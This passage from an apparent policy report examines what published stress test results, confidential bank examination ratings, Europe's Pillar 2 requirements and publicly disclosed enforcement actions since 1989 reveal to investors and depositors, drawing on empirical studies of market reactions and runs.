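In the first stage, when a bank's lowest projected tier 1 capital ratio was one percentage point higher than in the previous year's test, its shares rose by about 0.22 percent and its credit default swap spread fell by about 0.004 percentage points. (The tier 1 ratio is similar to the CET1 ratio but also counts some other kinds of capital.) In the second stage, an objection or similar decision by the Federal Reserve lowered the bank's share price by about 2.1 percent but had no significant effect on the spread. For example, Citigroup's overnight return after the 2014 objection was around the lowest 1 percent of its returns in the previous six months.

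The fall in the cost of default insurance after better results is the most useful part of this evidence, because it supports the researchers' conclusion that investors used the first-stage results to judge how safe each bank was. If a better result had meant only larger dividends, default insurance should have become more expensive, because money paid to shareholders is no longer available to repay debts.

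But a better result had only a tiny effect. For a bank whose shares are worth $100 billion, a result one point better was worth about $220 million to shareholders, while an objection from the Federal Reserve cost them about $2.1 billion. The fall in the spread would save someone insuring $10 million of the bank's debt about $400 a year. The effects of the results and the objections also can't be fully separated, since investors could use the first results to guess what the Federal Reserve would decide a week later.

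The two stages no longer exist in that form, and the stress capital buffer makes the two kinds of news harder to separate. The June 2026 results could not change any bank's current capital requirement, so a study of that month's abnormal returns would come closer to measuring the value of the results alone, though investors might still treat them as a hint about future requirements.

### Disagreement about the European tests

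Investors seem to have learned from the results of the 2011 European stress test, even though Dexia passed it and soon needed a rescue. According to a literature review by Sahin and colleagues, Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti found modest but statistically significant market reactions in *Supervisors as Information Producers* (2013) and concluded that investors had not been able to predict the results. Atif Ellahie also studied the 2011 results and found, as Flannery and colleagues summarize it, that publication helped investors tell strong banks from weak ones but increased uncertainty more broadly.

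In *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, Candelon and Sy (2015) compared several stress tests and found that, among those covering the whole European Union, only the 2011 test produced a significant negative reaction. They suggest that how supervisors govern a test can matter more to shareholders than the pass mark or the amount of data published. The negative reaction is consistent with the earlier evidence that Europe's detailed 2011 figures were useful, because what analysts learned from them may have lowered share prices.

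A negative reaction is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that the test exposed weaknesses, or that investors had hoped for a tougher test and a larger rescue.

The European Central Bank's review of banks in 2014 shows how far researchers can differ about one event. Sahin and colleagues describe four studies of it:

- Sahin and de Haan, in an earlier paper, found that most share prices and credit default swap spreads did not react, though some individual banks' did.
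- Carboni and coauthors found that the review produced valuable new information, and that investors marked down banks that were about to come under the European Central Bank's direct supervision.
- Lazzari and coauthors thought the review added little to what was already public. Nearly all banks' shares had negative abnormal returns, which these researchers attributed to investors realizing that the new supervisor would be strict.
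- Georgescu and coauthors found that the review and the 2016 stress test both contained new information, and that the weaker banks tended to react more.

Some of this disagreement arises because, as in the United States, investors learned about both the banks and their supervisor from the review, and this supervisor was new. Guerrieri and Modugno note that Georgescu and coauthors also found effects on the credit default swaps of the banks' home governments. Publishing a bank's weakness can therefore affect a country's borrowing costs if investors expect the government to pay for a rescue.

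Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara compared the losses that European stress tests implied with the losses banks later had, a check that does not depend on how investors interpreted the announcement. Sahin and colleagues report that the projections were good predictors. This is better evidence than a movement in share prices that the figures were informative, though it does not show that supervisors had to publish them.

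### Whether outsiders did less research

Goldstein and Sapra warned that publication could discourage investors from doing their own research and so make share prices less informative.

Heitz and Wheeler (2021), in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, tested this on American banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets. From 2015 to 2017, these banks had to run their own stress tests under a severe scenario from the Federal Reserve and publish some of the results. The researchers compared how these banks changed once publication began with how banks under $10 billion, which were exempt, changed over the same period. The larger banks published on different days, so a single piece of market news was unlikely to explain all their price reactions.

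Share prices and trading volumes reacted to the disclosures, so the disclosures apparently contained some news. But the number of analysts forecasting a disclosing bank's earnings fell by about 0.8, or 5 percent, relative to the smaller banks. Most of the analysts who left were experienced. The remaining analysts' forecasts became more alike and contained less information specific to the bank, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

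Heitz and Wheeler also measured how closely each bank's shares followed the market. If market-wide movements explain 30 percent of the variation in a bank's returns, the other 70 percent may reflect news about that bank. Once publication began, market-wide movements explained more of the disclosing banks' returns. Heitz and Wheeler take this as a sign that prices contained less information about individual banks.

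A more favorable explanation could be that the disclosures told investors what they needed to know about a bank's assets, leaving less to discover. If so, β should have fallen for banks with good results and risen for banks with bad results, then stayed stable for both. Heitz and Wheeler found no significant change in the average β of either group, and found that β was slightly less stable than before. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a small change in β would be hard to detect.

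The largest banks, however, attracted more analysts. Flannery and colleagues found that banks in the original 2009 test gained about four more analysts than other large banks did, while banks first tested in 2014 gained about one. They found no significant decline in forecast accuracy. Sahin and colleagues report that Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro also found no sign that publishing results had reduced the incentive to do research.

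Both sets of findings could be right. The Federal Reserve calculated the largest banks' results itself and used them to decide how much those banks could pay their shareholders, which gave analysts a new and important decision to predict. The mid-sized banks published part of their own calculations, which may have replaced some of the analysts' work without giving them anything new to forecast. The crisis had also made investors more interested in the largest banks, which could explain why some of the additional analysts began covering them.

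The decline at mid-sized banks is modest, and analysts are only one group of outside researchers. Hedge funds and lenders also study banks privately, but they are hard to count. Because the requirement lasted only three years, researchers could check whether the experienced analysts returned after it ended.

### Effects beyond the announcement

To judge the effect of publication properly, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. The closest American example is March 2011, when the Federal Reserve published no results for individual banks. According to Fernandes and colleagues, prices then moved by an average of 2.1 percent in either direction for tested banks and 2.0 percent for untested banks. A year later, when the Federal Reserve named banks again, the averages were 4.5 percent for tested banks and 5.0 percent for untested banks.

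Prices therefore moved about twice as much when the Federal Reserve published results for named banks. But the prices of untested banks' securities moved just as much as those of tested banks in both years, so the difference may have come from news about the economy. Some results also became public in 2011, because several banks announced their own. Flannery and colleagues found that option prices implied a large drop in uncertainty about bank shares in March 2011. Markets were calming down then after the earthquake that had struck Japan a week earlier, so the drop should not be attributed to the Federal Reserve withholding results.

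A study of a few days' prices also cannot show whether banks take fewer risks because they expect publication. Flannery and colleagues looked for longer-term changes in behavior and found no significant shift in the kinds of loans that tested banks made in response to the results, and no decline in lending between banks. The second finding is some evidence against the loss of risk sharing that the Hirshleifer effect predicts.

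The researchers acknowledge limits to both findings. Most of the tests took place when banks were doing fairly well, and the effect on lending between banks might be different in a crisis. The data also show only totals for each type of loan, so they would not reveal whether a bank gamed the test by choosing riskier loans of the same type.

Sahin and colleagues cite evidence from other studies that tested banks became safer by some measures, cut their dividends more than other banks and spent more on lobbying. But the tests affected how much capital these banks needed, so a confidential test with the same consequences might have produced much of this change.

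### Runs after publication

None of these studies tested directly for runs. Share prices and credit default swap spreads reflect investors' fear of a run, but a run would appear in a bank's deposits and short-term borrowing. American banks report their deposits every quarter, so researchers could compare uninsured deposits at banks with good and bad results before and after each announcement.

There is no well-known case of a U.S. bank suffering a run because of a poor published stress test result. The banks with shortfalls in 2009 gained value and raised capital. Silicon Valley Bank suffered a run in 2023, but the Federal Reserve had not yet included it in a published test.

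Tested banks in Europe have suffered runs, mostly after good results, as at Allied Irish Banks, Bank of Ireland and Dexia. Publishing those results may have done harm by making investors trust later ones less, but it did not expose these three banks as weak.

The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena is the closest example of a run after a bad result. In July 2016, the European Banking Authority's test showed that a severe recession would wipe out the bank's capital. The same day, the bank announced a plan to sell bad loans and raise €5 billion, but investors did not provide the money. Customers withdrew billions of euros that year, and the Italian government recapitalized the bank in 2017.

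The test result was probably not the main cause of the withdrawals, which took place over months rather than days. Investors had known about the bank's bad loans for years, and the Italian prime minister's defeat in a referendum that December made it even harder to raise capital. Still, the published result may have added to the withdrawals. In 2009 the US Treasury had offered capital before supervisors named the weak banks, whereas Italy and the European authorities did not agree on a rescue until the July after the referendum.

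## What confidential examination ratings would tell investors

Investors can react to published stress test results, but they never see a bank's CAMELS rating. A few researchers, many of them at the supervisory agencies, have compared these confidential ratings with share prices, bond prices and bank failures to see whether examiners had discovered things that investors learned only later. If so, publishing the ratings could have given investors useful information.

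### Separating what examiners know from what anyone could guess

A bad rating is news to investors only if they could not have predicted it from the bank's accounts. Researchers therefore predict each rating from public data and treat the gap between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiner's private information. Suppose a bank's accounts imply an 80 percent chance of a 2 and a 20 percent chance of a 3. Its expected rating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. If the examiner gives it a 3, the gap is 0.8, so the examiner apparently has bad news that is not in the accounts. If the examiner gives it a 2, the gap is −0.2, which is mildly good news.

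*The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 1998), the working paper behind a 2001 journal article, used public figures such as profits, debt and overdue loans to predict the confidential ratings of 1,079 national banks examined between 1986 and 1995. The predictions were right 79 percent of the time. Adding bond ratings and share prices made little difference, so missing public information probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

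They then studied the subordinated bonds of 61 parent companies from 1989 to 1995. Holders of these bonds are repaid after other creditors, so, like examiners, they care mainly about whether the bank will fail. They measured each company's risk premium, the extra yield investors demand over Treasury securities, and checked whether the gap in the ratings predicted how that premium would change.

Bad news did predict changes in the risk premium. When examiners had found unexpected problems within the previous four months, the premium tended to rise over the next nine. An extra 0.27 grades of bad news also went with a rise of about 0.28 percentage points in the same quarter, or 13 percent of the average premium. The same-quarter figure does not show who learned of the problem first, so the later increases are better evidence that examiners did. Good news did not predict changes, presumably because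 managers had already announced it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The median risk premium was 1.4 percentage points, but it reached 49 points at a company close to default. The sample had only 61 companies, so a few companies like that could have strongly influenced the estimates.

### What share prices and bank failures add

Berger and Davies (1998), in *The information content of bank examinations*, distinguish three reasons a bank's share price might react to an examination: examiners have checked that the bank's books are honest, supervisors may now treat the bank differently, or examiners have discovered something about its condition. In the 1994 version, Berger and Davies measured abnormal returns before and after each examination for banks whose shares traded on major exchanges from 1985 to 1989.

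Berger and Davies found that the private information behind downgrades had a substantial effect on share prices, while expected changes in supervision had a fairly small effect and checking the books had an effect close to zero. Share prices tended to fall after a downgrade but did not move after an upgrade.

Investors may have learned the bad news from the banks' quarterly reports. If an examiner makes a bank write off a loan, the loss appears in its accounts even though the rating stays secret. Publishing the rating would then mostly give investors the news a few months earlier. This would help someone about to buy the bank's bonds, but it is a smaller benefit than revealing something that would otherwise stay hidden.

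Investors also sometimes notice changes in a bank's condition before examiners do. Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that securities prices signaled changes in holding companies' ratings up to a year before supervisors made them. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors were generally worse than the stock or bond market at predicting changes in large holding companies' performance, unless they had recently inspected the companies on site.

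Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 184 companies, past changes in supervisors' ratings explained 4.1 percent of the variation in bond ratings that the bond ratings' own history did not explain. For measures such as share returns and insiders' shareholdings, the figure was 1.6 percent. Examiners' ratings therefore added some information about large listed companies, but not much.

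Supervisors probably have more to tell investors about small banks. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,245 ratings of bank holding companies, given on a separate 1-to-5 scale, from 2005 to 2023. The average gap between actual and predicted ratings was 0.22 grades, and it was about a fifth smaller for publicly traded companies. The predictions also used each company's previous rating, which is secret, so an outsider with only public data would predict less accurately.

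Publishing examination ratings would therefore reveal the most about banks with few investors to use the information. Large depositors at those banks would still have a reason to read the ratings, and to withdraw their money if the ratings were bad.

Gaul and Jones (2021) studied the longest record, from 1984 to 2020, in a working paper for the OCC. They found that both the overall rating and the management rating helped predict a bank's later performance and risk. The management result matters for the agencies' May 2026 proposal to give that component less weight, because it suggests that examiners' opinions of managers were more than personal impressions. But a rating can predict trouble that investors have also foreseen, so this finding supports publication less strongly than the evidence from bond prices does.

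### How quickly a rating goes out of date

In *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, Cole and Gunther tested whether CAMEL ratings or a statistical model using only public accounts better predicted which banks would fail. Recent ratings did better, but the model was usually more accurate when examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters.

In their bond study, DeYoung and colleagues found that only bad news less than six months old predicted later increases in the risk premium. They also cite O'Keefe and Dahl, who found that ratings became less reliable with age at banks whose finances were getting worse, but not at banks that were improving. Old ratings are therefore least reliable for worsening banks, which are the ones investors most need to know about.

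If a rating is useful for six months, a published rating would be out of date half the time at a bank examined every 12 months and two thirds of the time at a bank examined every 18 months. Publishing ratings after a year's delay would reduce the danger of a run but remove most of their value to investors. The delayed ratings would still help the public judge whether supervisors had noticed problems in time.

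### Whether another examiner would give the same rating

Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare their ratings. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank, a consistent difference between federal and state ratings of the same banks must come mainly from the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal examiners, so the leniency probably didn't just reflect a better understanding of local conditions.

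If these ratings were public, an investor who saw a bank's rating go from 2 to 3 would not know whether the bank had weakened or the federal examiners had returned. Naming the agency beside each rating would help. In 2019 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked for comments on how consistent their ratings were (*Agencies Seeking Feedback on Use of CAMELS Ratings*, ABA Banking Journal, 2019).

Examiners differ in toughness even within one agency. Beyhaghi and colleagues compared each Federal Reserve examiner's rating of a bank with how tough that examiner had been on other banks. If one examiner had been a full grade tougher than another on other banks, the tougher one rated a given bank about a quarter of a grade worse. Since examiners give whole-number grades, that is roughly like one bank in four getting a worse grade from the tougher examiner. The researchers found no sign that tougher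 examiners were sent to banks with worse ratings.

Investors could adjust a rating for a tough examiner only if they knew who had examined the bank. Naming examiners publicly would expose them to pressure from banks and their shareholders.

Standards also change over time. The same researchers found that ratings were 0.28 grades better than predicted, on average, at the most lenient point of the 2007–2009 crisis, and 0.08 grades worse in 2014. They were fairly lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Some of this variation may come from using one set of predictions for the whole period, since the same accounts can imply more risk in a crisis than in a boom. But if the leniency is real, published ratings would have understated banks' risk most when investors had the most reason to worry.

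### The case for publishing ratings

Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, who argued for heavier penalties on banks that mislead examiners, have made the fullest recent case for publishing the ratings. In *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they object that supervisors may let a bank sell shares to investors who know less about its weaknesses than the supervisors do. They compare this to an underwriter propping up the price of a new share issue. They also think publication would lead bankers to fix problems sooner, to avoid an embarrassing announcement, and would let the public judge whether supervisors were doing their job.

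Mehran and Spatt's later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog focuses on late downgrades. Supervisors told them that examiners sometimes wait several quarters before downgrading a bank that is plainly in trouble, because they fear being wrong or being challenged by the bank's managers. A large bank may get repeated private warnings instead. By the time the downgrade comes, the bank may have lost its chance to raise capital or find a buyer. Mehran and Spatt think that if ratings were public, analysts would notice the delay and supervisors would have to explain it.

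They accept that publishing the assessments of Silicon Valley Bank would probably not have saved it, because the assessments were inadequate. They call the fear of runs "likely a myth" and point to leaks of supervisory information that caused no runs. But they did not study how the banks' share or bond prices responded, and a few leaks are weak evidence of what would happen if every weak bank's rating were published.

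Opponents of disclosure usually reply that it could cause runs and reduce candor between banks and examiners, as DeYoung and colleagues summarize. They can also point out that confidential ratings already change what banks do. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that after a bank received a rating one grade worse than predicted, its assets fell by 5.9 percent and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Supervisors can therefore discipline a bank without telling its investors, if they downgrade it in time.

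A smaller step would be to publish only the date of each bank's last examination. Investors could then see whether supervisors had examined the bank since, say, a sharp rise in interest rates, without learning what the supervisors found. The dates would tell investors little while every bank was examined on the normal schedule. But an extra examination would look like bad news, so supervisors might put one off.

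### How publication could change the ratings

All of these studies used ratings that examiners expected to stay secret. If examiners knew investors would read the ratings, they might give different ones, even if banks were as candid as before.

Suppose the examiner of the bank with an expected rating of 2.2 suspects that several large borrowers are in trouble but cannot yet prove it. If the rating is confidential, the examiner can give the bank a 3 and ask it to investigate. A public 3 might cause depositors to leave, and the bank's lawyers would want to see the proof, so the safe choice would be a 2, which anyone could have predicted from the accounts. Investors would then learn nothing from the rating, and the examiner's suspicion would no longer affect how supervisors treated the bank.

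This is a serious problem for Mehran and Spatt's argument about delay. If examiners already hesitate to downgrade a bank in private because they might be wrong, they would have more to fear from a public mistake, which could start a run. Analysts might criticize them for waiting, but probably only after the bank's troubles were obvious, whereas the bank would object to a downgrade immediately.

Publication could also make examiners too strict, because they may fear having given a 2 to a bank that soon fails. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that public scrutiny after the 2008 crisis was one reason for tougher ratings. Because publication could change how examiners rate banks, the 1998 estimate of how well ratings predict bond prices may not hold for published ratings. Agencies could test this by publishing some banks' ratings and measuring whether the gap between actual and predicted ratings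 shrinks.

### Europe's published capital requirements

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes one result of its examinations but keeps the scores behind it secret. Every year it reviews the largest euro-area banks and sets a Pillar 2 requirement for each, which is extra capital for risks that the general minimum does not cover. In January 2020 it published these requirements bank by bank for the first time, and they averaged about 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The ECB does not publish each bank's Pillar 2 guidance, a further amount of capital that it recommends but does not require.

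Investors can infer from a requirement of 3 percent that supervisors consider a bank riskier than one with a requirement of 1.5 percent. They can also work out how close the bank is to automatic limits on its dividends. They cannot tell whether supervisors are worried about its loans, its managers or its business model. Publishing only the requirement keeps the details of an examination confidential while giving investors the figure that affects them most directly.

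There is better evidence on how banks respond to capital requirements than on how they respond to the publication of those requirements. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied the confidential requirements that British supervisors set for individual banks before the financial crisis. Banks whose requirements rose lent less, while branches of foreign banks, which were exempt, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. Because a confidential requirement can change a bank's lending, similar changes at euro-area banks after 2020 would not show that publication had caused them.

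The effects of the European change are hard to measure. Many listed banks had already announced their requirements, so much of the information was old. Within weeks of the change, the pandemic had disrupted bank lending and share prices, and the European Central Bank had relaxed the rules on what kinds of capital could meet the requirement. Researchers could compare banks that had announced their requirements earlier with those whose requirements first became public in 2020, since both groups went through the pandemic.

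## Public and confidential enforcement actions, before and after 1989

Since 1989, American regulators have had to publish most of their formal enforcement actions, the legally binding orders and agreements that require a bank to change. They had issued such actions since 1966 but mostly kept them secret. Researchers can therefore compare supervision with and without publication, which they cannot do with ratings that have always been confidential.

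### From a promise to an order

Supervisors turn to enforcement, which can take several forms, when a bank has not fixed a problem raised in a matter requiring attention (MRA) or when a problem is too serious for an MRA.

| Measure | How it works | Legally enforceable | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The bank's directors vote to make certain repairs | No | No |
| Commitment letter | The directors promise the repairs in a letter to the agency | No | No |
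| Memorandum of understanding | The bank and the agency both sign a list of repairs | No | No |
| Written agreement | Both sides sign, and the agency can punish a violation | Yes | Usually |
| Consent order | The bank accepts a cease-and-desist order without a hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Contested cease-and-desist order | The agency issues the order after a hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Civil money penalty | The agency fines the bank or the people responsible | Yes | Yes |

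A memorandum of understanding and a consent order can require the same changes. Suppose examiners want a bank to raise its capital ratio to 9 percent by June. If the bank agrees to this in a memorandum and misses the deadline, supervisors can press it again or start a formal action. Missing the same deadline under a consent order lets them seek a fine for the violation. Depositors would know about the consent order but not the memorandum.

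Each agency has a manual for choosing among these measures. The OCC and the FDIC have traditionally presumed that a bank with a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5 needs a formal action, while an informal one is often enough for a bank rated 3. Examiners also consider whether managers are willing and able to fix the problems. Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, cite a count of 2,398 formal actions that the FDIC took on safety and soundness grounds from 1980 to 1995. Banks rated 4 or 5 received 89 percent of them, so a reader who sees such an action can make a good guess at the bank's confidential rating.

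Outsiders can compile a list of formal actions but not of informal ones, because the agencies do not name the banks that receive informal actions. *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) uses a commercial database of 16,667 formal actions, including many minor ones. The annual number peaked at 874 in 2010. Fewer than a quarter of the banks that received a formal action also had to pay a fine, and most actions stayed in force for two to four years.

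### What the law makes public

The FDIC tried to publish its enforcement actions before Congress required it to. In February 1985, it proposed announcing every week the names of the banks involved. Continental Illinois, a bank with $40 billion in assets, had failed nine months earlier. Banks said the announcements would cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan. The FDIC's board still voted in May to publish final actions, starting in 1986. But a new chairman, William Seidman, preferred to wait for the OCC and the Federal Reserve to join, and the policy stalled.

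Congress imposed the policy on all of them in August 1989, in a law that responded to the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations. The provision is section 1818(u) of title 12 of the US Code. In the text that the Federal Reserve reproduces, each agency must publish the following every month:

- any final order from an enforcement proceeding
- any written agreement or statement that the agency can enforce
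- any change to, or termination of, an order or agreement it has made public

An agency may delay publishing an order for "a reasonable time" if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten the safety and soundness of an insured bank. The law sets no maximum delay, but the agency must eventually publish the order. The exception for written agreements is broader, because an agency may withhold one altogether if it decides that publication would be contrary to the public interest.

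The publication requirement does not cover informal actions because the agencies cannot enforce them. However, the law requires the agencies to keep records of informal enforcement agreements for at least six years, and it gives them no authority to withhold anything from Congress.

The 1989 law originally covered orders but not written agreements. As Jordan and colleagues point out, a bank could try to stay out of the news by negotiating for an agreement instead of an order. Bank of Boston announced in October 1989 that it was negotiating one, although it did not have to. Reporters then questioned its rival Bank of New England, which had to admit it already had one. Its managers said they had not considered the agreement material. The bank failed in January 1991. By then, Congress had extended the law to agreements signed after November 29, 1990.

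### How supervisors changed

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) is the fullest study of the change. It found that once actions became public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on information that outsiders could also see.

To make the comparison, the researchers had to find actions that had been secret. Several requests under the Freedom of Information Act failed, so they worked backward from the notices that regulators publish when an action ends. For example, if a regulator issued an order in 1987 and lifted it in 1990, the 1990 notice gave the bank's name and the original date. The 2019 draft covers 1985 to 1997 and includes 1,105 commercial banks that received their first severe formal action. It compares many of them with banks of similar size in the same county that did not receive one.

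Kleymenova and Tomy estimated the chance that a bank would receive its first action in a given quarter, based on its size, capital, bad loans, profits and cash. In the 2019 draft, a bank in the same condition was about five times as likely to receive a first action after the law changed as before. The table shows how much each public measure mattered, given as the likelihood of an action for a bank at the 75th percentile of the measure divided by the likelihood for a bank at the 25th.

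| Public measure | Before August 1989 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital ratio | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Return on assets | About 1 | 0.76 |

Before 1989, a bank with a high capital ratio was almost as likely to receive an enforcement action as one with a low ratio, but afterward it was 45 percent less likely. The size of the change depends on the version of the study. For bad loans, Chicago Booth's summary of the July 2020 version gives 1.48 before 1989 and 1.75 after, a much smaller increase.

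According to the same summary, the documents also became 46 percent longer and took another 5.5 years of education to understand. They contained more standard wording, so readers did not necessarily learn more about the bank from the extra length.

The 1989 law also gave regulators stronger powers, and it came during a banking crisis. Either could explain why they acted more often. The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from differences in local newspaper circulation. After the change, regulators were 40 percent more likely to act in counties with higher circulation, and they acted 31 percent faster. The new powers applied everywhere, so they would not by themselves explain this difference.

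The fivefold increase is probably too large, because the draft misses some confidential actions. If a regulator issued an order in January 1985 and lifted it three years later, no public notice appeared. Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by going back only four years before the law, but because actions lasted two to four years, they must still have missed some early ones. For the 2020 version, they added some actions from 1983 and 1984 found in the National Archives.

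### What happened to deposits and to the banks

Depositors reacted to the published actions, though the effect of publication itself seems moderate. In the 2019 draft, total deposits in the three years after an action, relative to the years before it, were 3 to 7 percent lower when actions were published than when they were secret.

The draft reports that uninsured deposits fell much more than insured deposits, by 24.9 percent against 15.0 percent. These figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to declines of about 22 and 14 percent. They compare banks that received a published action with similar banks that received none, so they include the effects of being a troubled bank under orders to change. Such a bank may shrink on purpose because a smaller bank needs less capital.

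The 2022 article reports that uninsured deposits fell most at banks whose enforcement actions appeared in the news. In the draft, local papers covered about one action in ten. But the link between coverage and deposits depends heavily on adjusting for banks' size, profits and cash. Before those adjustments, the draft finds that coverage makes almost no difference to uninsured deposits.

A bank's total deposits can also hide a run by its uninsured depositors. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) tracks individual accounts at one distressed bank day by day. Uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, but as the bank approached failure, new insured deposits largely replaced their money. This shifted risk from the uninsured depositors to the deposit insurance fund.

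Banks with published actions also improved their finances faster. In the 2019 draft, their capital ratios rose 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points more than those of the comparison banks, depending on the method, and their share of bad loans fell about 0.7 points more. Some of the capital estimates could be due to chance.

Yet the July 2020 version found that banks were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail after a published action than after a secret one, and that those that failed did so nearly nine months earlier. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this to depositors withdrawing their money. At least two other explanations are possible. A 1991 law required regulators to close banks quickly once their capital was almost gone. And an action that ended before August 1989 left no public notice, so a bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would be missing from a sample built from those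 notices. Omitting such banks would make banks in the secret period look safer than they were.

Earlier failure is not always bad, because an insolvent bank that stays open can keep losing money at the insurance fund's expense. But publishing enforcement actions may have destroyed banks that could have recovered in private. The failure rates do not show how many banks were in each group.

### Share prices of the named banks and their neighbors

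Jordan and colleagues studied how investors reacted when 35 listed bank holding companies announced formal actions between 1989 and 1994, and published a revised version of the study in 2000. They used an event study to measure abnormal returns over the three days around the first public news, which usually came from the company before the regulator published anything.

The average abnormal return was −5 percent. The fall persisted, and over about a month the shares did about 8 percent worse than the market. Companies that had not yet reported losses had the largest falls.

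| Quarters with a loss in the previous year | Companies | Average abnormal return (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −8.4 |
| 1 | 7 | −7.4 |
| 2 | 14 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.3 |

The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because investors who had already seen three quarters of losses learned little from an enforcement action. Regulators' greater reliance on public information also supports only limited conclusions. They may have paid more attention to banks' accounts than before 1989, but some of their actions still surprised investors.

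The companies did not suffer runs in the quarter of the announcement. Total deposits fell by an average of 1.7 percent. Large time deposits, which were mostly above the insurance limit, fell by 10.3 percent, while small ones hardly changed. Three companies lost more than 10 percent of their deposits. One had lost its largest depositor for an unrelated reason, and the other two were cutting their deposit rates, which a bank desperate for deposits would not do.

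Other banks' shares reacted mainly when those banks resembled the one in trouble. Across all the announcements, banks in the same region had an average abnormal return of −0.15 percent, which could easily be chance. But shares of other New England banks fell by 2.6 percent after the announcements by Bank of Boston and Bank of New England, which came a day apart. Shares of the seven with the most commercial property lending fell by 6.1 percent, while those of the seven with the least fell by 0.2 percent. Investors seem to have treated the news as a warning about property loans rather than about all banks.

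Because this happened during a serious banking crisis, it is good evidence that regulators can publish severe criticism of individual banks without starting a general panic. It is weaker evidence about the most fragile banks, because Jordan and colleagues left out four companies whose shares had already fallen below $2, where small price movements can be misleading. They also had no confidential actions to compare with, so the fall in share prices reflects both the expected cost of obeying the order and the effect of learning about it.

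### Whether supervisors avoid publication by acting informally

The main worry about section 1818(u) is that supervisors will choose a memorandum of understanding because a consent order would become public. The bank prefers the memorandum for the same reason and may offer to cooperate in return. The public would then learn less, and the supervisor would have no enforceable order if the bank broke its promise.

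Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and later a director of the Swiss bank UBS, raised a similar concern while arguing for more disclosure. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) quotes his proposal to publish matters requiring immediate attention and "4(m) agreements", both of which are confidential. The agreements restrict a holding company that no longer meets certain capital or management standards. Dudley thought publicity would push managers to fix problems, but warned that immediate disclosure could make supervisors reluctant to issue negative findings.

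Kleymenova and Tomy found that formal enforcement actions became more common after a 1989 change in the law made them public. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that publicity would deter supervisors from acting. Supervisors apparently feared criticism for inaction more than they feared causing withdrawals. The study controlled for banks' condition, so the increase does not simply reflect the larger number of weak banks in the early 1990s.

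But the study does not measure informal actions, and supervisors may have used them more for some banks than for others. Suppose two banks are equally weak, but one's weakness shows in its public accounts while only examiners know about the other's bad loans. After 1989, supervisors might have given the first bank a consent order, which they could easily defend in public, and the second an informal memorandum. The total number of formal actions could still have risen. This would fit the finding that supervisors relied more on public information, and it would mean that publication worked least well for banks whose problems were known only to examiners.

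Distance also seems to affect the choice. In the 2019 draft, banks farther from their regulator's office were more likely to receive a formal action. Kleymenova and Tomy suggest that regulators spend less time negotiating with distant banks. If so, whether the public learns of a bank's problem depends partly on how long its regulator is willing to negotiate.

Using confidential memoranda in place of some published orders could be useful. The threat of publicity could make a memorandum more effective, because a bank that wants to avoid a published order has a reason to comply quickly. The agencies could test this with the records they must keep of informal actions. They could compare banks with the same rating and similar problems to see whether those that received a memorandum fixed their problems as fast as those that received an order.

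### How the 2026 standards move the boundary

The OCC and FDIC rule that took effect in November 2026 changes which findings can become public, although it does not amend section 1818(u). It defines the "unsafe or unsound practice" that can justify a formal order, as Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains, and sets a higher standard for finding such a practice than for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA).

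If a profitable bank had poor controls over how its traders valued their positions, examiners could once have called the controls themselves unsafe and sought a public consent order. Under the new rule, they need to show that the controls are likely to cause material financial harm. If they can show only that harm could reasonably be expected, they may issue a confidential MRA. If they cannot show even that, they may only offer an observation. The OCC and FDIC can still issue a formal order if the bank has broken the law.

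The OCC and FDIC (2026) say in their joint release that the change is meant to give priority to material financial risks over policies, processes and documentation. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

A higher standard for orders should reduce the number published, even if supervisors do not mind publicity. A fall in orders after 2026 will therefore be hard to interpret, because it could also mean that banks have become safer. The remaining orders may alarm depositors more, since an order based on an unsafe practice will now mean that the agency has found material harm or thinks it likely. Supervisors worried about runs would then have more reason to choose a memorandum.

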